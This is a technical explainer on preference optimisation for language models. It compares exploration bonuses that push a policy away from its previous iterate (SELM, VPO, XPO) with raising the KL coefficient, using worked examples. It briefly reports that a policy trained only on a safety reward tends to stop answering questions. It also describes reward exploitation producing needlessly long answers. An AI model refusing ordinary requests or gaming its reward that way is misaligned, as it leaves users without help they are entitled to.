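# Exploration bonuses that push a language model away from its previous iterate, and how they differ from a larger KL coefficient

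## What is trained in each round, and which two KL terms are involved?

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or another model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked responses more probable relative to the lower-ranked ones. Developers often repeat this in rounds, each time collecting responses from the newest model. Training can only reinforce responses that have been collected and ranked, so it will rarely reinforce the best answer to a prompt if the model almost never writes it.

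Some methods deal with this by adding an exploration bonus to the training objective, a term that rewards the new model for moving away from the previous round's model. Three groups proposed such methods in May 2024: SELM (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Self-Exploring Language Models*), VPO (Cen, Mei and colleagues, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*) and XPO (Xie, Foster and colleagues, *Exploratory Preference Optimization*).

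The bonus is added to a training procedure that already penalises movement away from an earlier model. Both the bonus and the penalty are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Whether the bonus simply cancels part of the penalty depends on which earlier model each term refers to and which distribution comes first inside each divergence.

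### From comparisons to a loss

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a distribution a policy, and those working on preference optimisation have adopted the term.

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how the rankings come about. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each response has a numerical reward r(x,y), and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

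P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. This freedom to shift rewards comes up again in the derivation of the bonus.

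Given a reward, the usual aim is not to maximise it outright. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective

maximise E_{y~π}[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. As an example of the second problem, the paper notes that a policy that only maximises a "safety reward" tends to stop answering questions.

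The objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, gives a short way to see why. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges to β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best available move is to bring that divergence to zero by setting π equal to π_r.

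The solution reweights the reference model. If two responses are equally probable under π_ref and one has a reward higher by β, the solution makes it e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other. Xie and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, so a reward difference of 0.5 makes the better response e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. Even so, a response with a probability of one in a billion under π_ref remains very rare, and a response with zero probability under π_ref still has zero probability in the solution.

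Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry probability gives a loss on the policy itself:

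L_DPO(π; π_ref) = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

where the average runs over the preference data, y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It turns the trained policy into a reward model of sorts, one that scores a response by how much more probable training has made it.

A gradient step on this loss pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. If π equals π_ref at the start, both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) and every pair has weight one half. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so both responses may become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. The probability they lose then goes to unranked responses.

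### One round of iterative DPO

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical round in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. For each prompt, they sample K responses from the latest policy, π_{t-1}, and score them. They keep the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discard the rest. They then train on these pairs with the DPO loss, starting from π_{t-1}, to get π_t, which supplies the responses for the next round.

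Their ranker is the policy's own implicit reward minus a length penalty, whereas most methods use an outside judge. They added the penalty because the responses preferred under the raw implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. SELM uses PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues split the roughly 61,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset into three portions, one for each round, and sample only one new response per prompt. PairRM ranks that response together with the chosen and rejected responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three form the new pair, so a new response ranked in the middle is dropped and does not contribute to that round's preference loss.

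Xie and colleagues also ran three rounds, sampling two new responses per prompt and using a separate preference model to judge them. They distinguish this iterative form of DPO, which samples a large batch from each policy and updates rarely, from online DPO, which updates after every new pair.

### Which earlier model?

The initial model, π_0, is the model before the first round. The previous iterate, π_{t-1}, is the output of the round just finished. The reference model is whichever policy the loss uses as its baseline. All three are the same in the first round, but in later rounds methods differ in which policy they use as the reference.

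SELM resets the reference model to the previous iterate in every round, and so do Chen and colleagues. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this as the typical practice. For XPO, Xie and colleagues instead kept the same supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the reference throughout. Xiong and colleagues likewise define the KL penalty relative to π_0. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports experiments of both kinds, with either the previous model or the initial model serving as both starting point and reference in every cycle.

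If the reference is reset to the previous iterate each round, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in that round, but not its total distance from the initial model. Suppose that training solves the objective exactly and that the reward is the same in every round. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β), and the second gives π_2 ∝ π_1·exp(r/β), which is π_0·exp(2r/β). After T rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with coefficient β/T. Three rounds at β = 0.1 with resets therefore allow as much movement from the initial model as one round at 0.033, whereas with a fixed reference the effective coefficient stays at 0.1 regardless of the number of rounds.

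There are arguments both for resetting the reference each round and for keeping it fixed. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues for resetting. When later data contain winning responses that the initial model almost never writes, the margin against a fixed reference can become so large that the logistic function flattens and the gradient vanishes. *TPMM-DPO* describes a drawback of resetting. Noisy preferences in one round distort the policy, and because that policy becomes the next reference, the error passes into the next objective. Both mechanisms are plausible and can operate in the same run, so the choice probably depends on how noisy the judge is and how far the data drift.

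The bonus has its own baseline, which need not be the reference model. Cen and colleagues write the bonus in the most general form, with a "calibration policy" π_cal, and observe that the other two methods correspond to different choices of π_cal.

| Method | Penalty measured from | Bonus lowers the probability of responses from |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | previous iterate | previous iterate |
| XPO, main algorithm | initial model | initial model |
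| XPO, experiments | initial model | the policy that generated the round's data |
| VPO | usually the initial model | a calibration policy fixed in advance; in one experiment, a buffer of stored responses |

The phrase "away from the previous iterate" exactly describes SELM and XPO as its developers ran it, but only loosely describes XPO's main algorithm and VPO.

### The two directions of KL

For two distributions p and q over responses,

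KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)).

KL(p‖q) is the average, over responses drawn from p, of how much higher each response's log probability is under p than under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes which distribution the responses are drawn from, and usually changes the value substantially.

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. The old policy p gives the common responses, A and C, a probability of 49% each and the rare response, B, 2%. The table compares four candidates for the new policy q, using natural logarithms.

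| New policy q (A, B, C) | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Even: 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Peaked: 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| C almost gone: 94.9%, 5%, 0.1% | 0.67 | 2.69 |
| B promoted: 10%, 80%, 10% | 2.63 | 1.48 |

If only the even and the peaked policy are available, minimising KL(q‖p) selects the peaked one. Its samples are mostly A, which is also common under p, and giving C little probability adds little to the divergence because q rarely samples C. This is called mode-seeking. Minimising KL(p‖q) selects the even policy, because the samples now come from p and half of them are C, each of which adds a large term to the divergence if q gives C almost no probability. This is called mass-covering. If q could equal p, both criteria would select that policy, so the labels apply only when an exact match is out of reach.

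The labels are also rough guides for language models. Going by the labels, supervised fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities, because it minimises KL(data‖π), and reinforcement learning should lose them. Lambert points to work in which this expectation fails, and says the mistake comes from picturing a policy with a single peak, when language models have many.

The bonus maximises KL(p‖q), where p is the old policy, rather than minimising either divergence. Of the four policies, the one that has almost deleted C now ranks first, and the even policy, which ranked first under minimisation, ranks last. Cutting C from 5% to 0.1% adds 1.89 to KL(p‖q) but only 0.19 to KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) has no upper limit, because log(p/q) grows without bound as q approaches zero. Xie and colleagues clipped the log-ratio in their bonus to between −500 and 500 to keep training stable. "Mass-covering"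 describes the effect of minimising KL(p‖q), so it would be a mistake to apply the word to a term that maximises it.

In the last row, the policy moves to a response that the old one rarely wrote, which is what the designers of a bonus hope for. KL(p‖q) is high here too, at 1.48, but a high value can result from either discovering a new answer or losing an old one. Distinguishing the two requires the preference loss and the ranking of the next round's samples.

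According to Lambert, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracks KL(π_0‖π), which has the two distributions in the same order as the bonus, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence from the initial model rather than the previous iterate, and on data from a new task, so the finding does not show that a bonus causes forgetting. It is still another good reason to monitor KL in this direction and check for forgetting.

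### Names, and the two objectives side by side

Most papers call the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), the "reverse KL", as do Xiong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Lambert. By that convention, the divergence in the bonus, KL(π_{t-1}‖π), is a forward KL. Some papers call it "reverse" too, understandably, since it reverses the order used in the penalty. Because the names are inconsistent, it is safer to check which distribution comes first.

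With the order written out, the two ways of changing a round of DPO are these.

Larger KL coefficient: minimise L_DPO(π; π_ref) with β replaced by some β′ > β.

Exploration bonus: minimise L_DPO(π; π_ref) + αβ·E_{y~π_{t-1}}[log π(y|x)].

Here α is the bonus weight. Because π_{t-1} is fixed during the round, the added expectation equals −KL(π_{t-1}‖π) plus a constant. Lowering the expected log-probability of the old policy's responses is therefore equivalent to raising this divergence.

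In SELM both KL terms compare the same two models, but the formulas give two reasons to doubt that the bonus is equivalent to a smaller β. The divergences run in opposite directions. The terms also enter at different points, since β belongs to the reward-maximisation problem that DPO solves, while the bonus is added to the loss that fits the preference data. These differences don't guarantee that the bonus works as intended. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that under KL regularisation the existing bonuses steer exploration towards responses to which the reference model already gives high probability, which is close to the opposite of their purpose.

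## What does raising the KL coefficient change?

Raising the KL coefficient β affects the updates differently in reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty than in DPO. Reinforcement learning subtracts β·KL(π‖π_ref) from the expected reward, so the penalty has its own gradient. DPO starts from the closed-form solution to the same problem, so β appears only as a factor inside the loss. With exact rewards and full optimisation, both methods reach the same policy, but real runs stop well short of the optimum, so the different updates can produce different policies.

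In a small example, the prompt is "Name a prime number", and the initial model writes "seven" with probability 0.6, "nine" with 0.3 and "two" with 0.1. The two correct answers each have a reward of ln 2, about 0.69, and "nine" has a reward of 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model a judge prefers a correct answer to "nine" two-thirds of the time.

### An explicit penalty pulls the policy back

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write the gradient of the penalised objective in a form equivalent to

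∇J = E_{y~π}[ ∇log π(y|x) · ( r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) ].

The KL penalty lowers the reward for a sampled response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and raises the reward for one that has become less probable. If every reward were zero before this adjustment, the penalty would bring the policy back to π_ref.

Suppose training has reached probabilities of 0.8 for "seven", 0.1 for "nine" and 0.1 for "two". The reward pushes "seven" further up and "nine" further down, and the penalty pushes each in the opposite direction. For a policy with one adjustable logit per answer, the combined gradient on "nine" is −0.050 at β = 0.1 and +0.060 at β = 1. At β = 1 the update makes this wrong answer more probable, because the policy has already moved further than that coefficient allows. Raising the coefficient of an explicit penalty can therefore reverse an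 update as well as shorten it.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gradient by the solution it leads towards, which is the exact solution of the penalised objective. A higher β moves that solution closer to the reference model.

Lambert describes a controller from the first work on training language models with human feedback that adjusted the KL coefficient, β, during training. It raised β by up to 2% per step when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowered β when the KL fell below the target. Most current recipes use a small constant β, and many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have no KL penalty. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version had β = 0.

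### In DPO, β only weights the pairs

For a single ranked pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives a descent step along

β·σ(−β·m) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ),

where m = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) measures how far training has widened the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Both β and the reference model appear only in the factor in front, which is always positive. No value of β can make one pair's update point back towards π_ref, a property that Zhang and colleagues use in their case for the exploration bonus.

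β does change how soon a pair stops contributing. At the start m is zero and the factor is β/2, so it is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. Once m has reached 5, meaning that the odds of the chosen over the rejected response have grown 148-fold, the factor is 0.007 at β = 1 and 0.038 at β = 0.1. A higher β therefore pushes harder on a pair at first, but the push fades sooner. The larger initial factor matters less than it appears to, because Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels any factor that all gradients share. But the relative sizes of the factors still determine which pairs dominate a batch, so β can change the direction of the batch's average gradient even though it doesn't change the direction of any single pair's gradient.

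DPO pulls the model towards the reference only when the data contain opposing judgements. If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ in a fraction p of comparisons, the updates from both rankings sum to a net factor of β·(p − σ(β·m)), which turns negative once m is large enough. For "seven" against "nine", p is two thirds and the factor reaches zero at β·m = ln 2. At β = 1 that doubles the odds of "seven" over "nine", and at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1,024. But if a pair occurs only once, its loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever the value of β. Opposing judgements on similar prompts probably limit that growth somewhat, but much then depends on when training stops.

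The explicit penalty also applies to any text the policy samples, while the DPO loss applies only to responses in the ranked data. If training moves probability from both responses in a pair to some unranked text, an explicit penalty can count against that text as soon as the policy samples it. DPO has no corresponding term, and raising β doesn't add one.

### What no value of β changes

At the optimum of a single round the two cases coincide. GX-Chen and colleagues write the relation between any two responses as

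log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The first term on the right comes from the reference model and the second from the reward. Raising β shrinks the second.

"Seven" and "two" have the same reward, so the second term is zero and β drops out. "Two" was one sixth as probable as "seven" in the initial model, and it remains so for every β. To become equally probable, it would need a reward higher by β·ln 6, or 1.79β. If a rarer response has a higher reward, it becomes the more probable one when β is small enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the better of two answers had a reward of 1.0 against 0.75 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula put the crossover at β = 0.132, and the better answer did become the more probable one in the trained policy as β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10.

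Lowering β therefore does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common answer that is equally good. If an exploration bonus does, no setting of β can reproduce that effect.

Raising β can preserve variety, but only the variety that the reference model already has. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a sweep of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, using an explicit penalty for diverging from the initial policy. On the PantryPlan task, the initial policy scored 0.91 on the paper's measure of conditional diversity. Training at β = 0.3 gave a score of 0.931, and 82.5% of problems had at least one correct answer among eight samples. Replaying correct solutions found earlier in training, a rival method, gave 0.557 and 79.7%. On the MathIR task, β = 0.3 preserved slightly more diversity than replay (0.099 against 0.039)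 but prevented most of the learning, with a success rate of 20.7% against 81.6%.

### Fixed and reset references over many rounds

With a fixed reference model and exact rewards, every round has the same optimum, π_0·exp(r/β)/Z. Further rounds improve the reward estimate and bring the policy closer to this optimum, but do not change it.

With resets the factors of exp(r/β) multiply, so T exact rounds give

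π_T ∝ π_0·exp(T·r/β).

If the reward or the coefficient varies between rounds, the exponent is the sum of r_t/β_t over the rounds. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify this procedure as mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes each step relative to the current point instead of a fixed origin.

When the reference is reset to the previous iterate each round, the KL coefficient β acts as a step size. After T rounds, the log-odds between two responses contain a constant term from the initial model π_0 and a reward term proportional to T, so the initial model's relative influence shrinks as 1/T. Doubling β halves the reward term's growth per round, so the policy needs twice as many rounds to reach the same point. With a fixed reference, β instead determines where training ends.

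| Training | "seven" | "nine" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Fixed reference, β = 1, any number of rounds | 0.706 | 0.176 | 0.118 |
| Fixed reference, β = 2, any number of rounds | 0.658 | 0.233 | 0.110 |
| Reset, β = 1, after 1 round | 0.706 | 0.176 | 0.118 |
| Reset, β = 1, after 3 rounds | 0.814 | 0.051 | 0.136 |
| Reset, β = 2, after 3 rounds | 0.744 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
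| Reset, β = 2, after 6 rounds | 0.814 | 0.051 | 0.136 |
| Reset, any β, in the limit | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |

Resets eventually remove the wrong answer, "nine". In every row, "two" remains one sixth as likely as "seven", although its probability rises slightly as "nine" disappears.

That constancy depends on the judge scoring the two correct answers equally. Suppose the judge scores "two" lower by 0.1 without justification, and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the odds of "seven" over "two" rise from 6 to about 16 and stay there. With resets, they reach about 120 after three rounds and keep growing. Raising β to 0.2 only delays this, since the odds then reach 120 after six rounds. A small, consistent bias in the judge can therefore eliminate a good answer. This helps explain why *TPMM-DPO* attributes over-optimisation in iterative DPO to the moving reference as well as to the choice of β.

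Resets nevertheless have a good theoretical case, provided that the reward can be trusted. Huang and colleagues studied plain policy-gradient training with an explicit penalty for moving away from a fixed base model. In a problem they constructed, the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. During training, the probability of that response can fall to an exponentially small value even while the average reward rises, and recovery then takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and for every value of the penalty coefficient β.

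The KL penalty must be weak for the policy to end near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty doesn't stop a response's probability from falling. At β = 0.01, the penalty adds only 0.14 to the reward of a response that has become a million times rarer than under the reference, and the policy hardly ever samples that response, so the addition rarely applies. A stronger penalty would protect the response, but with a fixed reference it would also keep the policy far from the maximum reward.

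Resets remove that dilemma, since many short steps can cover a distance that a strong penalty prevents the policy from covering in one. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the average reward after T rounds is within β·log(C)/T of the maximum, where C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. Approximate rounds also work if the errors are small, though the tolerance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of rounds. On most prompts, every intermediate policy then writes a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Huang and colleagues also cite another group that found in practice that the penalty towards a fixed reference came to dominate the loss, and so periodically reset the reference.

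However, their guarantee covers only the total probability of all the best responses, not how it is divided among them. In the prime-number example, the total rises from 0.7 towards 1, but "two" never becomes more likely relative to "seven". The result concerns policy-gradient and related methods with observed rewards, and the full convergence proofs cover only a simplified class of policies. It therefore applies to iterative DPO by analogy at best.

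Preferences that no single reward can represent cause a different problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses rounds in which the current policy partly determines both the next reference and the next samples. Its main results are for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that replaces the reward with a response's win rate against the sampled alternatives. That win rate changes whenever the sampling policy changes, so the exponents no longer add up to T·r/β. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, aggressive updates on the policy's own samples can make the policy oscillate indefinitely. If the judges' ordering is consistent and sufficiently strong, the same settings can collapse the policy onto a few responses. The paper also proves that the policy converges under some settings, and finds similar behaviour for DPO.

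Few experiments isolate the effect of the reference model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports repeated DPO on a model trained to have a persona, with the initial model's completions as the rejected responses and β values from 0.025 to 0.4. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, neither of the two traits shown, "lucky" and "misanthropy", grew stronger over the cycles. This would be expected with a fixed reference, but restarting also discards the previous cycle's weights, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

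### Anchoring to two policies at once

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback already restrains the policy in two ways. PPO, its most familiar algorithm, penalises distance from π_0 and also clips updates that stray too far from the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints increasingly conflict as the two policies move apart, because the new policy must stay close to both. Their method, DAR (Dual-regularized Advantage Regression), replaces the pair with a weighted sum:

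maximise E_{y~π}[A(x,y)] − β·( λ·KL(π‖π_0) + (1−λ)·KL(π‖π_t) ).

Here π_t is the current policy, and A is the advantage, the reward minus the current policy's average reward on the prompt. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1 (the paper writes it as α). Because the logarithms add, the two penalties equal a single penalty towards a mixed reference proportional to π_0^λ·π_t^(1−λ), up to a constant. The optimum is

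π_{t+1} ∝ π_0^λ · π_t^(1−λ) · exp(A/β).

Setting λ = 1 gives a fixed reference and λ = 0 gives a full reset. With exact rewards, π_T is proportional to π_0·exp(c_T·r/β), where c_0 = 0 and each round gives c_{t+1} = 1 + (1−λ)·c_t. For λ between 0 and 1, the accumulated reward does not grow without limit, because c_t converges to 1/λ and the policy converges to π_0·exp(r/(λβ))/Z. At λ = 0.1, the first three rounds give c = 1, 1.9 and 2.71, close to the 1, 2 and 3 of a full reset, but c never exceeds 10.

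Mixing lets a developer control separately two effects that would otherwise depend on a single coefficient. The product λβ determines where the policy ends up, while β sets the size of the first step. A developer can therefore raise β to be more cautious in each round and lower λ so that the policy still ends up in the same place. The probability of "two" stays at one sixth that of "seven" throughout, since neither parameter affects the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers.

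In practice, DAR samples several responses from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, weighting each by (π_0/π_t)^λ·exp(A/β). It rescales the advantages within each batch, caps the weights, and never solves a round exactly, so the limit above is only a guide to its behaviour.

The cleanest test of the mixed reference is a version of PPO that keeps the usual clipping and adds both penalties. On a helpfulness task, it beat standard PPO in 60.4% of direct comparisons, and its win rate against the initial model was 90.4%, compared with 80.9% for PPO. DAR, applied to Qwen2-7B, averaged a 92.4% win rate against the initial model over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the strongest of the other methods. Much of that lead comes from summarisation, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%. The mixed reference doesn't explain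 all of the improvement, because a variant with the same objective but ordinary policy-gradient training was unstable and its reward collapsed.

He and colleagues also plot reward against KL and find that DAR reaches higher reward at lower KL. But they measure DAR's KL from the mixed reference, which follows the policy as it moves, and the baselines' KL from the fixed one, so the KL values are not really comparable.

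Their ablation of λ is the most relevant to the choice between fixed and reset references. With β held at 0.05, reducing λ steadily improved performance and lengthened the responses. At λ = 0, which removes the anchor to the initial model, the policy began to exploit the reward. Its answers became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-text marker.

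## Where does the exploration bonus come from?

The exploration bonus began as a change to how researchers fit reward models. The divergence from an earlier policy appears only at the end of the derivation, after DPO's substitution replaces the reward model with the policy.

### Optimism in reward fitting

Preference data leave many rewards undetermined. Suppose judges have often compared "seven" with "nine" as answers to "Name a prime number" but have never seen "two". Fitting a reward model to these comparisons determines the difference between the rewards for "seven" and "nine", but any reward for "two" fits the data equally well.

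Optimism breaks such ties by choosing the reward model with the highest achievable reward. The usual justification, given by Xie and colleagues, is that the policy earns a high reward if this favourable estimate is right, and if it is wrong, acting on it produces the comparisons that correct it.

In the simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues take as their starting point, training chooses the reward function r to

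minimise L_BT(r) − α·max_y r(x,y),

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data. No term here measures uncertainty. Raising the reward of a response that judges have repeatedly rejected increases the loss, whereas raising the reward of an untested response costs nothing, so the optimism falls mainly on untested responses. Cen and colleagues trace this way of biasing an estimate towards high reward to work by Kumar and Becker in 1982 on adaptive control.

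The more common approach estimates the uncertainty explicitly. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), for example, fits a reward model to all the data so far, adds a bonus derived from a confidence bound, and takes the policy that is optimal for the sum. Cen and colleagues note that such bounds are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks, let alone language models. An alternative is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but this takes a lot of compute.

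### A precedent in deep reinforcement learning

A bonus for distance from earlier policies existed before anyone derived one from optimism about rewards. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the loss L of an ordinary algorithm to

L − α·E_{π'}[D(π, π')],

where π' comes from a limited set of the most recent policies and D measures the distance between two policies. Their inspiration was novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects for new behaviour and ignores reward altogether.

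In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to earn a reward of 1 in the far corner, while rewards of 0.001 scattered in the middle encouraged it to stop early. On a 200-by-200 grid, the agent with the distance term averaged 0.208 over its last ten episodes, and both comparison agents averaged 0.010. Without the small rewards, the agent with the distance term averaged 1.000 and the other two averaged zero.

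Hong and colleagues had to clip D because very large values destabilised training, much as Xie and colleagues later clipped their log-ratio. They also adjusted α by 1% at each step to keep the distance near a target. For one algorithm, they made the weight depend on each earlier policy's performance, so the agent moved away mainly from the poor ones. SELM has no such weighting and relies on the preference loss to preserve what worked.

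For discrete actions, their distance was KL(π‖π'), with the new policy first. SELM uses the opposite order, which favours different changes. Among the four candidate policies compared earlier, KL(π‖π') is largest for the policy that promotes the rare response B, not the one that almost deletes C. SELM's order is convenient for language models because training can estimate the term from responses the old policy has already generated, whereas KL(π‖π') would require new samples from the policy being trained.

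### SELM's derivation

Zhang and colleagues make two changes to the simple objective. They measure reward relative to the reference model's average, and they add the usual KL penalty. The optimism term becomes α·max_π F(π; r), where

F(π; r) = E_{y~π}[r(x,y)] − E_{y'~π_ref}[r(x,y')] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the inner maximum, hold r fixed. The baseline, E_{y'~π_ref}[r(x,y')], does not depend on π, so the best policy is still π_r, the exact solution of the usual penalised objective. That objective has a maximum of β·log Z(x), so

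max_π F(π; r) = β·log Z(x) − E_{y'~π_ref}[r(x,y')].

Next, write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does: r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z. Its average over the reference model's responses is −β·KL(π_ref‖π_r) + β·log Z. Subtracting this from β·log Z cancels the Z terms and leaves

max_π F(π; r) = β·KL(π_ref‖π_r).

The best penalised policy beats the reference model's average reward by β times the divergence from the reference model to that policy. In the prime-number example with β = 1 and the true rewards, log Z is 0.531 and the reference model's average reward is 0.485. The difference, 0.045, equals KL(π_ref‖π_r).

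The last step replaces the reward with the policy throughout. The loss to minimise becomes

L_DPO(π; π_ref) − αβ·KL(π_ref‖π),

which is the same as adding αβ·E_{y~π_ref}[log π(y|x)], apart from a constant. The derivation works for any reference model. SELM repels the policy from its previous iterate only because it resets π_ref to π_{t-1} in every round.

The resets also change which responses count as untested. Standard optimism takes into account all the data observed so far, but SELM trains each round on only one portion of the dataset. If judges settled the quality of a response in the first round, it can therefore count as untested again in the third, except to the extent that the model's weights retain the earlier result.

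The table shows what happens to "two" when the data compare only "seven" and "nine". In every row, β is 1, the rewards of "seven" and "nine" are ln 2 and 0, and the preference loss is the same.

| Reward for "two" | Probability of "two" under π_r | Best value without the baseline | Best value with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0004 | 0.406 | 0.490 |
| 0.69 | 0.118 | 0.531 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 1.255 | 0.539 |
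| 5 | 0.908 | 2.794 | 1.878 |

The bonus can therefore favour a policy that writes "two" more often relative to "seven", which no choice of β does when the two rewards are equal. But the last column also rises when the reward for "two" falls to −5. Because the average is subtracted, either raising or lowering an untested response's reward can increase the margin.

Far from the reference model, the gain per unit change in reward approaches 1 − π_ref(y) when the reward rises and π_ref(y) when it falls. For "two", these are 0.9 and 0.1, so raising its reward gives a much larger gain than lowering it. For an untested response with a reference probability of 0.6, lowering the reward would give the larger gain. The baseline therefore turns optimism about all untested responses into something closer to a preference for rare ones.

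### Why the rewards need a fixed zero point

Without a baseline, the objective isn't well defined, because Bradley-Terry determines rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every reward in the example changes neither the loss nor the optimal policy, but it raises the best achievable value from 0.531 to 10.531. An optimiser could keep raising this value forever without learning anything about which responses are good.

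DPO removes this freedom in a way that makes the plain optimism term useless. Its implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), always has log Z = 0. For the optimal policy in the example, the implicit rewards of "seven", "nine" and "two" are 0.163, −0.531 and 0.163. These are the original rewards minus 0.531, so the best achievable value is zero. It is zero for every other policy's implicit reward too, so a term that favors high values can't distinguish between policies. SELM's baseline avoids both problems, because a constant added to every reward raises the reference model's average by the same amount and cancels.

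Cen and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the zero point themselves. They consider only reward functions whose average is zero over responses from a calibration distribution, π_cal:

E_{x, y~π_cal}[r(x,y)] = 0.

Let J*(r) be the best penalised value, β·log Z(x) averaged over prompts. From DPO's formula, r(x,y) − β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β·log Z(x) for every response, so its average can be taken over any distribution of responses. Under π_cal the reward averages to zero, which leaves

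J*(r) = −β·E_{y~π_cal}[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The constraint on r can then be dropped, because every policy is optimal for some reward function that satisfies it. Online, when new comparisons will follow, VPO minimises

L_DPO(π; π_ref) + αβ·E_{y~π_cal}[log π(y|x)],

which repels the policy from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference model, this is SELM's loss.

The choice of π_cal determines which changes to the policy increase J*. If π_cal puts all its probability on "nine", J* is 0.531 at the optimal policy in the example, which measures how far the log-probability of "nine" has fallen. If π_cal puts all its probability on "seven" instead, J* is −0.163 for the same policy, and making "seven", the correct answer, less probable would increase J*.

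In the online language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues used responses that the policy had written and the judge had rejected as samples from π_cal. Li and colleagues object that these responses do not satisfy the zero-average condition, but that alone is not a serious problem, because shifting the rewards makes the average zero over any fixed distribution. The more important mismatch is that the theory assumes π_cal is fixed and independent of the algorithm, while the rejected responses change with the policy.

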